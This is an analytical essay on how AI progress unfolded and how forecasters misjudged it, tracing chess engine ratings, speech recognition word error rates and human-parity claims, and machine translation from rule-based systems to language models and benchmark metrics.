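The top rating rose by 303 points in 2008. A normal year would have brought 57, and the other 246 amount to the four-year discontinuity that AI Impacts reports. Two things had changed at once. The Swedish testers moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a much faster one with four processor cores, and Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1. AI Impacts quotes an earlier analysis by Katja Grace, who noticed that the average program on the list gained about 120 points at the same time. Two other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, jumped by roughly 120 points less. That leaves about 180 points for Rybka. (A reply under *A closer look at chess scalings* treats the jump as an artefact of the Swedish list, which is hard to reconcile with what Grace found on the other two.)

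Rybka's share of the jump came from better evaluation of positions. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) credits this to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tuned the evaluation by testing changes in play. The top rating then stayed almost flat for five years, and by 2013 it was slightly below where the old trend would have put it. The gain had arrived early, so a forecaster who took 2008 as the start of a faster trend would have been badly wrong by 2013. Programs had already passed the best human players two years before the jump, while ratings were rising at their usual rate, so the jump didn't change who won.

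Other evidence also suggests that software accounted for a large share of the progress. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs on the Swedish list all ran on the same type of computer, and the top rating still rose by 226 points, or 38 a year. Regan cites a test in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat one ten years older running on hardware 50 times as fast. The final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), rates Arasan 23.4 at 3444 on the four-core computer of 2008, which is 206 points above the best program of 2008 on the same machine. Moving Arasan to the testers' newer hardware added only 79 points.

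*A closer look at chess scalings* describes the most direct experiment, which slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, by repeatedly halving the number of positions it could examine per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500 to 4,300, lowered it by 335. At the speed of a good 1997 home computer, Stockfish still played at about Kasparov's level. On home computers, the programs of the time didn't reach that level until around 2006. Better software therefore improved play about as much as roughly ten years of hardware progress, though according to the paper, the matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

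Programmers might not have been able to write Stockfish 8 in 1997, because they tune modern programs by playing enormous numbers of test games, which takes computing power that hardly anyone had then. Some of what looks like software progress therefore comes from using better hardware for development rather than play.

Software also changed how search depth and computer speed related to playing strength. Newer programs examine unpromising moves less deeply, so searching one more ply multiplies the computation by less than two, down from about six. But each extra ply also adds less strength. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, a reply to a question about Thompson's rule put the gain at about 50 points per ply. *The New Chess World Champion* reports that the gain from doubling a computer's speed also fell, from about 50 points in the mid-2000s to about 30 by 2014. A forecaster who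 kept assuming 200 points per ply would have predicted ratings far above the real ones.

### Did neural networks change the trend?

Until the late 2010s, the best programs relied on evaluation rules that people had designed, even when computers tuned the weights. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned chess by playing against itself, and DeepMind's chart showed its Elo rating just below 3500. Lc0 follows the same approach. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, kept the program's search but added a neural network for evaluation.

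This was a real change of method, but it barely shows in the Swedish ratings. Stockfish 11 finished on 3529 and Stockfish 12 on 3547, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either. The year-end record rose by 56 points a year from 2017 to 2020 and by only 4 a year from 2020 to 2023. Lc0 became the first program rated above 3600 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), but further games lowered its rating to 3586.

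The rating itself may be part of the problem, because draws limit how high it can go. If a human rated 2800 draws one game in 50 against a program and loses the rest, the program's rating cannot go above 3600. To reach 4000, it could allow only one draw in 500 games. The same limit applies between programs, which often draw with each other. Pohl partly avoids this limit by starting games from unbalanced positions. On that test, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19 in September 2026, or about 30 a year. Chess programs are still improving, but the old metric had stopped registering much of the improvement. Neural networks may have kept the trend going when hand-written evaluation was running out of improvements, although we cannot tell from the ratings whether they did.

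### After the crossing

Before computers could beat the best chess players, they changed what people knew about the game. Masters had long believed that a king and rook defending against a king and queen must stay close together. In the 1970s Thompson computed perfect play for the ending and showed that the defender can often separate the rook from the king and hold out for up to 31 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle in 1978 and failed to win. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move, the last the rules allowed.

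This kind of correction became routine once strong programs ran on home computers. Players now use these programs to prepare and check their games, and AI Impacts suggests that the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, would probably have been lower without them. Cheap engines also brought cheating, and Regan turned to statistical methods of detecting it after accusations at the 2006 world championship. Even so, human players have improved very little compared with the machines. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* lists Carlsen first in mid-2026 with a rating of 2841, ten points below Kasparov's old peak. He could expect to score between 1% and 2% against the last program to lead the Swedish list.

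For a while, the strongest chess came from people and computers together. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. These teams worked because the partners were about equally strong and made different mistakes. Once programs were 500 or more rating points ahead, a human who overruled one was usually wrong. No rating list covered the teams, so the end of their advantage is hard to date, but it probably lasted little more than a decade. People who expected lasting partnerships between humans and AI often cited these teams, but a forecaster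 in 2005 who projected the programs' ratings ten years ahead had good reason to doubt that the teams' advantage would last.

Making programs strong at chess did not produce general intelligence, although some of the pioneers had hoped it would. Claude Shannon, who worked out in 1949 how a computer might play, admitted that the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would serve as "a wedge" for more significant ones. In the 1950s, Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program meant to imitate how grandmasters think, which according to Dr. Dobb's took more than an hour over each move. The pioneers' hope was reasonable, since the only good chess players then were people who were intelligent in many other ways. But the winning programs relied on examining huge numbers of positions, which was of little use for understanding a sentence or recognising a face. AlphaZero's learning method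 did carry over to shogi and Go, but Stockfish cannot play even checkers, which a computer already played fairly well in 1957.

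## Did speech recognition reach human level by gradual improvement?

In chess the two sides meet and one of them wins. Speech recognition has no such contest, so researchers compare a machine's transcript with one made by careful listeners and count the differences. The usual metric is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "meet her at the station on Friday" and the transcript reads "meet at the nation on on Friday". The system dropped "her", replaced "station" with "nation" and added a second "on", so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. The harmless extra "on" counts as much as the error in the meeting place. The WER can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

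### Pierce's noisy train

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter arguing that general speech recognition was nowhere in sight. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his reasoning. People hear very little of what others say and fill in much of the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because they keep guessing what the speaker means. A machine would therefore need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker. Pierce also thought special-purpose recognisers could do very little, and he called the research a deception and a waste of money. Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research for several years.

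In *The Case for the Voice Typewriter*, Samuel (1973) argued the opposite, that understanding speech is much harder than writing down the words. If so, a machine might transcribe well without understanding anything.

Many researchers shared Pierce's view of what a machine would need. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, who had co-written the 1957 chess forecast, recommended using six levels of knowledge, from sound up to meaning. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, people expected the higher levels to require breakthroughs in AI. The approach that won was much simpler. It looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

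P(sounds | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of the recorded sounds if the speaker said those words, and the second is the probability that a speaker would say them.

Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, explain how systems of the time estimated both. The system divided the recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and matched each slice to one of, say, 256 standard patterns. For each speech sound it had a *hidden Markov model*, usually a chain of three states for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state had its own probabilities of producing each pattern and of moving on to the next state, and multiplying these probabilities along the recording gave the first term. The second term came from counting short sequences of words, typically three at a time, in millions of words of text. These counts were a poor substitute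 for knowing what a conversation is about, but they let the system do some of the guessing that Pierce had described.

### The dispute over gradual improvement

John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz reported at a US National Academy of Sciences colloquium in the early 1990s that the word error rate (WER) in the US military's research programme had fallen by a factor of five in five years. No single idea was responsible. Modelling each sound together with its neighbours roughly halved the errors, and so did tracking how the sound changed from one slice of audio to the next. Research groups tested their systems on the same recordings every six to nine months and copied whatever had worked.

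Stephen Levinson, who introduced the session, asked how the best systems compared with people. The two speakers and many others replied that the systems' error rate was only about ten times that of people, and that the eventual human-like systems would strongly resemble the existing ones. If error rates had kept falling fivefold every five years, systems would have reached human level in about seven years, around 2000.

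Levinson (1994), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, disagreed with both claims. He compared his colleagues to astronomers who predicted the positions of the planets by adding epicycles (circles upon circles). Those predictions were good, but real progress came from asking what forces moved the planets, from which their positions could be derived. He thought a machine that worked out the meaning of speech would likewise get the words as a by-product. Researchers had already tried using meaning to improve transcripts, which he considered backwards. He thought it highly unlikely that incremental improvement would ever handle ordinary conversation in ordinary surroundings, and cited Hubert Dreyfus's warning that nobody reaches the moon by climbing a tree. He predicted painfully slow progress, then a scientific revolution, and human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years.

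Levinson half admitted a weakness in the astronomy analogy. Epicycles could predict planetary positions more accurately than the first crude version of the correct theory. If an astronomer wants only positions, adding enough refinements to a wrong theory might be sufficient, and the same might be true for someone who wants only a transcript.

Makhoul and Schwartz's results also gave their own side reason for caution. On sentences from a naval database with a 1,000-word vocabulary, quadrupling the training data halved the errors, perhaps because the test and training sentences followed the same patterns. But on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the data had recently made no significant difference.

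### The stall

Researchers moved on to harder recordings, especially telephone conversations, in which people hesitate, mumble and correct themselves. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* that accuracy had flattened out in 2001 at 80%, against as much as 98% for people, and that more data and computing power no longer helped. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found no change. Fortner concluded that the approach of the past two decades had reached a dead end, which is a limit claim in the sense used for the chess programs.

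Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a speech company, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means nothing unless the task is specified. Commercial telephone systems averaged more than 90% accuracy and reached the high 90s when a question had only a few expected answers. The Pentagon's research agency had cut some speech projects but had also started a large one to interpret speech and text in many languages. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* made the fair point that Fortner was mostly describing stalled accuracy and research.

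Two of his figures also look wrong in hindsight. He gave 2002 as the last year of official tests on conversational speech, but later papers use test sets from government evaluations in 2003 and 2004. His 98% for humans was probably too high for telephone conversations, where professional transcribers later had error rates of 5% to 11%. If his 80% for machines described similar recordings, machines made roughly two to four times as many errors as people, not the ten times he claimed. But Pieraccini didn't dispute that progress on open conversation had stalled, and only hoped that "some smart kid" would find a better recipe.

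### What neural networks replaced

The better method was already old. Makhoul and Schwartz had described systems that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models and made 10% to 20% fewer errors, but computers were then too slow to exploit them fully. From about 2010, researchers could train much larger networks.

According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, neural networks first replaced one component. Older systems used mixtures of bell curves to estimate how well a slice of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model, and a neural network now made that estimate. Engineers kept the existing framework, including the states, the search for the best sequence of words and, at first, the word counts, so decades of earlier engineering remained useful.

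Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, give enough detail about Microsoft's system to see what each change was worth on Switchboard, a standard set of telephone conversations between strangers:

- With neural networks for both sound and language, increasing the training recordings from 300 to 2,000 hours lowered one model's WER from 7.7% to 6.6%.
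- With the full 2,000 hours, adding neural language models to the old word counts lowered it from 8.6% to 6.6%.
- Combining many models lowered it further, to 5.8%.

More data helped once the models could use it, contrary to what Fortner had inferred from the stall. But no single step took the system to human level, and most of Microsoft's models still used the three-state chains of the early 1990s.

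### Two measurements of human error

To claim human parity, Microsoft needed a human error rate for comparison, but the commonly cited figure of 4% came from a personal communication that nobody could trace. The company already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, so the researchers added the test recordings to one week's batch without comment. The second test set, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's own later measurement.

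| | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Each set has about 21,000 words, so Microsoft's lead on Switchboard came to about 20 words.

The human figures differ mainly because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. On CallHome they dropped "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, compared with 20, 18 and 15 for IBM's best transcriber. IBM chose its three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the guidelines for these recordings. They listened three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. A fourth person then checked their work, but this lowered the error rates by less than a percentage point, so the extra care on the first pass probably explains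 most of the difference. IBM's figure is also the best of the three transcribers' scores, although even the weakest had a WER of only 7.8% on CallHome.

Microsoft therefore matched professionals doing routine work, while IBM compared its system with an expert taking unusual care. Both are reasonable thresholds. They are less than one percentage point apart on Switchboard, but on CallHome the machine was level with the professionals and far behind the expert.

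Switchboard scores also made the systems look better than they were. Saon and colleagues found that 36 of the 40 test speakers appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. CallHome was therefore the better test of how a system would handle new speakers.

By 2022 the best published WER on Switchboard was 4.3%, below either human figure. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, then paid a linguist to correct the reference transcript. Many of its errors came from a script that expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the corrections and a fairer scoring scheme, the same IBM system had a WER of 2.3%. Four commercial human services scored between 4.3% and 13%, even though the linguist could consult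 their transcripts but not the machines'. Machines had clearly overtaken ordinary paid transcribers on this test, but nobody rescored IBM's careful expert against the corrected transcript.

### The state of the art in 2025 and 2026

The leading systems no longer use most of the old framework. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 models on 11 sets of recordings. The most accurate models in English combined a neural network that analyses sound with a large language model that produces the text. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* puts the best average WER in late 2025 at 5.63%. New models had lowered it to about 5.3% by spring 2026.

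Machines now do well even in the kind of noise Pierce had in mind. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people from diverse backgrounds to transcribe sentences mixed with background noise. They averaged 85.6% word accuracy. Parakeet, a model trained on some 120,000 hours of English, reached 95.0%. QuartzNet, a much smaller model that writes each word without considering the others, was almost as accurate as the people on clean recordings but fell to 58.2% in noise. Parakeet's advantage may come from its noisy training data as much as from its knowledge of language. IBM's professionals would probably also have done better than these 20 people.

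Several voices at once are much harder to transcribe. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports error rates for seven leading systems of 30% to 39% on clean recordings of meetings and 36% to 50% on noisy ones. Missing words were the most common type of error for every system. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on audiobook sentences that researchers had replayed in a room with several people talking and recorded from a distance. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. People also struggle with such recordings, so these figures don't show how far machines are behind people. If the user wants only one voice transcribed, engineers can help the system follow it. In *The Voice on the Line* (2026), locking on to the caller's voice lowered the average WER on nine sets of calls and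 meetings from 46.76% to 14.77%.

Newer models also write fluent text that nobody spoke, an error older systems rarely made. De Oliveira and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper sometimes repeated itself so often that its WER on a single recording exceeded 2,000%. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports that when names and numbers were silenced in a public test set, some models wrote the missing words anyway. Some also reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts, but mostly stopped when a synthetic voice read the same text. Most of the 11 models showed some sign of fitting the test, so public scores overstate how well models transcribe new recordings, much as Switchboard scores did because of its repeated speakers.

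### Whose speech?

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. Makhoul and Schwartz tested a system trained on native speakers of American English. It made eight times as many errors on four people from outside that group, one of them British. Two minutes of recordings from each person cut those errors by a factor of five.

Beaver (2022) collected more recent figures in *Is AI at human parity yet?* Commercial services had error rates of 14% to 18% on podcasts by native speakers, but averaged 32% to 59% for non-native speakers in another study. For people with speech disorders, the rate was 78% to 89%. The ratios between these rates are rough because the recordings differed and the systems are now several years old. The problem persists, though. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked a linguistically diverse group of Americans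 to say street names, and 15 models from leading companies got 44% of them wrong on average.

For some speakers, what counts as human level depends heavily on who is listening. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a model built for one person with severely impaired speech. Strangers who listened to short recordings understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants got an average of 71% of the characters wrong. The best of them got 42% wrong, significantly fewer than the model.

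### Which error rate was good enough?

Speech recognition became useful long before anyone claimed human parity. In 2010, Fortner put the error rate for open conversation at about 20%, but hundreds of thousands of people were already using speech recognition by telephone to check flights, book trains and manage bank accounts. Those systems had error rates below 10%, and they worked because they asked narrow questions and could recover from mistakes. Dictation software that accepted continuous speech had been on sale since 1997, and Pieraccini thought it worked for people with a strong reason to persist, such as a disability or thousands of words to dictate every day.

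Voice search spread on smartphones in the early 2010s, when the best error rate on Switchboard was probably still above 10%. Companies could use billions of typed queries to learn what people were likely to ask, and users could see the result on a screen and try again.

The 2016 parity announcement didn't mark a comparable change in use. In 2022 Beaver still found that automatic transcripts of his video calls ranged from very good to unusable, depending on the speaker, the vocabulary and the surroundings. For clear telephone speech, though, machines had become a cheap substitute for paid transcribers. In Faria and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's commercial service had a WER of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents a minute, while a human service with a WER of 4.8% cost $1.25 a minute.

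Beaver explains why no single word error rate marks the point at which a system becomes useful. A system with a 15% error rate can still serve people well if the errors fall on words such as "uh", but even a 1% error rate can be too high if the errors include the words the task depends on. A forecaster who wants to know when people will trust speech recognition for navigation should measure how often it gets street names wrong.

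### How the predictions turned out

Pierce was right that general speech recognition was a long way off, since it took more than four decades, but the telephone services showed that special-purpose systems could do more than he thought. His main argument was partly right, because good recognition does depend on guessing from context, and the best systems now include large language models. But Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers using statistics about words, with nothing close to a native speaker's intelligence. This fits Samuel's distinction between transcribing and understanding.

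The majority at the colloquium were right that gradual improvement would lead to human-level transcription on a demanding test, but they badly underestimated how long it would take. Makhoul and Schwartz expected speech recognition to be everywhere "in a few years", and the parity claim came more than 20 years later, after a long stall and a change of method. The systems of 2016 still resembled those of the early 1990s, with neural networks replacing some parts, but today's leading systems resemble them much less.

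Fortner described the stall accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He had evidence that one method had stopped improving with more data, but this didn't show that the next method would stall too. Within seven years the error rate on Switchboard was below 6%. Insiders such as Huang, Baker and Reddy were also cautious. In 2014 they still allowed another 40 years for machines to match people in everyday situations, though that is a much higher threshold than Switchboard.

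Levinson forecast the slow progress better than his colleagues did, but he did not foresee how it would end. Machines matched human transcribers on colloquial telephone speech without the revolution he thought necessary. The language models in current systems bring in far more knowledge of language than word counts did, but they don't support his view, because engineers use them to produce better transcripts, and he had called that use of meaning backwards. It is too early to judge his date, because 40 to 50 years from the proceedings means 2034 to 2044. To fulfil his forecast, machines would have to match people everywhere, including in crowded rooms, on street names and with speakers whom strangers find hard to understand.

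## What changed when machine translation improved?

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had held the first full-time research post in machine translation, told his colleagues that they could not reach their goal of a machine that translates as well as a qualified human, with nobody checking the result. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a child called Little John finally finds his toy box.

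In "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big pens, playpens and toy boxes are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice, except by some arbitrary fix that would fail on the next example. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign of the writing tool would correctly interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" but misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen."

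Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even a vast store of facts wouldn't be enough. Someone who knows a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed how a machine could do the same.

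He admitted such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they appeared even occasionally, a person would still have to check the machine's work. His threshold was therefore about reliability, and a system could come very close to human quality on average without reaching it.

Bar-Hillel also warned against the "80% fallacy". A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of word meanings. A program that cut these to about 80 would look nearly finished, but that many remain if four words still have three possible translations each. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times as much effort as the rest, and a few per cent to be impossible. By 1962 he was saying that automatic translation would never match qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

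### The cost comparison of 1966

John Pierce, who dismissed speech recognition in 1969, had already chaired ALPAC, a US National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also found no shortage of human translators that would justify the expense. It recommended supporting research in linguistics and practical aids for translators. American funding for machine translation then largely stopped for more than a decade.

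Pangeanic, a translation company, summarises the committee's figures on cost. Government agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. The committee assumed that people took twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation, and counted their time as a cost. By that calculation, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than about 20 readers. Editing made the machine output easier to read, but took so long that documents spent 109 days in the Air Force's system.

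The same calculation implies that raw machine output was already the cheaper choice for a document with only a few readers. If a machine saves S dollars on a document and costs each reader r dollars in lost time, it is worth using for up to

n = S / r

readers. With a saving of $20 and a loss of $1 per reader, the limit is 20 readers, and better output that halves the loss raises it to 40. As quality improves, machine translation can therefore spread gradually from documents with a handful of readers to those with thousands. The formula leaves out the cost of a serious mistake, which was what worried Bar-Hillel.

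### From rules to language models

For the earliest systems, programmers wrote a dictionary and rules for analysing a sentence, replacing its words and putting them in the right order for the other language. The 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University used about 250 words and six rules. Developers improved these systems by adding more words and rules, but each new rule could interfere with the old ones.

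Statistical translation was a change of method. Bar-Hillel's survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising colleagues for overrating statistics. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers, some of whom had worked on speech recognition, reused the formula from that field, replacing the sounds with a French sentence and the spoken words with an English one. They used the Canadian parliament's bilingual records to estimate how likely a French sentence was as a translation of an English one. Later systems translated short phrases instead of single words. Engineers then scaled the method, and by 2007 Google was counting word sequences in about two trillion words of text.

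Neural translation, which began in about 2014, was another change of method. A network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers and produces the translation one word at a time. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on different parts of the source for each new word. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout and is much easier to train at large scale.

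Language models use the same kind of network. Developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of which isn't translation, and then to follow instructions. This is mostly scaling, though the training data also changed. Researchers now also use more computing power on each translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write a series of candidate translations, refining them successively. Other models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best.

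### A score that stopped working

For most of this period researchers tracked progress with BLEU, a metric that Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002. It counts how many of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also appear in a human reference translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the machine's text is shorter than the reference, in which case B is less than 1 and lowers the score. People usually multiply the result by 100.

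In French, *parc* can mean either a playpen or a park. Suppose the reference is "the boy found his box in the playpen", and two systems produce these translations:

| Translation | Words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy found his box in the park | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 84 |
| the child discovered his box in the playpen | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 54 |

The system that lost the playpen gets a much higher score. In practice, researchers pool the counts of matching word sequences over a whole test set, which cancels out many accidents of wording. BLEU worked tolerably while systems were poor, because garbled sentences share few word sequences with any reference translation. Once most sentences were right, the remaining differences from the reference were often other acceptable wordings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that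 a few very bad systems could account for much of the metric's apparent agreement with human judges.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict human ratings, but developers can train their systems to score well on these metrics too. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Its developers had used similar metrics to train it, and human judges generally ranked it lower. In Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on the automatic metrics, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for a human translation. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error most of the metrics weren't designed to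 detect.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *In the Blind* when they used automatic metrics to choose the best candidate translation for each of 3,277 documents. More than 140 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, including fluent Russian where the task called for Kazakh.

### Google's jump in 2016

In September 2016 Google announced a neural system that, according to the paper by Yonghui Wu and colleagues, reduced translation errors by an average of 60%. This figure is based on people's ratings of translations, not a count of errors. They rated translations of 500 isolated and fairly simple sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed 60% of the gap between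 the old system and the humans. Across language pairs, that share ranged from 58% for English to Chinese to 87% for English to Spanish.

*The New York Times Magazine* reported that Google's neural system improved translation overnight by roughly as much as the old phrase-based system had in its lifetime. Google launched the old system in 2006, so this would be a discontinuity of about ten years, far larger than the one in chess in 2008. It came from a change of method, and a forecaster extending the phrase-based trend would not have predicted it.

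The jump improved the service for people who were already using it. Google said in April 2016, before the switch, that its translator had more than 500 million users and handled 100 billion words a day. The old system had been good enough for years to give people the gist of a foreign web page.

### Parity for sentences, but not for articles

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that machine translation had reached human parity on Chinese-to-English news. They used a standard WMT test set of about 2,000 sentences. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with a translation, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, and its best system met that definition.

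Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and human ones. The translators judged accuracy against the Chinese source and fluency from the English alone. Some saw single sentences and others whole articles.

| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
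| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead on accuracy for single sentences could easily be chance, since each row has about 200 judgements. When raters read whole articles, they clearly preferred the human translations for accuracy. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it could use different names for the same thing within an article, which nobody reading a single sentence would notice.

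Antonio Toral and colleagues looked at where the Chinese sentences came from. Translators had produced about half of them from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and closer to its source language. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but the team found no significant difference on the rest. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

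Microsoft's translation result was valid for the test it ran, as its speech recognition result had been two years earlier. But the system failed the harder test, which was the relevant one for anyone hoping to publish machine-translated articles.

### Did translation require understanding?

While Microsoft was preparing its claim, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was testing Google's system on passages he cared about. He published the results in *The Atlantic* in January 2018. In an excerpt in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he is baffled that thoughtful people found so little to criticise in such programs.

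One of Hofstadter's tests described a couple who have his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google Translate produced the equivalent of "there is his car and his car". A human translator would notice that this loses the distinction between the two owners and rephrase it. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed strings of words without knowing that words stand for anything. He did not rule out machine understanding in general, but he thought this kind of program bypassed it.

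Hofstadter later fed translation programs nonsense. *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (Mind Matters, 2022) quotes him as granting that they "have improved". In a 2023 interview, he said that language models were making some of his core beliefs collapse. His original examples are now a weak test of machine translation, because recent models may well have been trained on the good translations he printed next to the bad ones.

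Bar-Hillel's sentence was never as clear as he thought. For *Human Translateability Test* (1959), Ellis read it to eight people without the surrounding story. Their replies included "It doesn't make sense", and one person asked whether "pen" was short for penitentiary. In an informal test into Italian a few years ago, GPT-4 translated "pen" as the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL translated it as an enclosure of the kind used for sheep. An enclosure makes sense if Little John lives on a farm, but the translation doesn't prove that either program compared sizes.

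Larger sets of new sentences are better evidence. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) proposed using pairs such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the translator has to decide what "it" refers to in order to choose the pronoun. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,200 Chinese-to-English tests of this general kind, which date from about 2020. A system passed a test if it gave the right translation a higher probability than a wrong one. The neural systems tested got at most about 60% right, and guessing would have got 50%.

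By then, anyone looking for failures had to keep switching to different systems. Davis's *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* lists easy sentences that Google Translate got wrong in 2016. For later versions, Davis tested DeepL and, by March 2023, ChatGPT.

The search for texts that models mistranslate has since become a large collaboration. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. It includes only those on which nearly all of the leading models tested made a specified mistake. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses into Czech as women. On 911 of the hardest texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate about 2%. These figures don't measure performance on ordinary texts,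 because contributors chose examples that models failed.

When the researchers told the models what mistake to avoid, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some instructions gave the answer away, for instance by stating the right meaning of a word. But a model that mistranslates "nurse" is failing to use a fact it hardly needs to be taught, that record-holders in a men's race are men.

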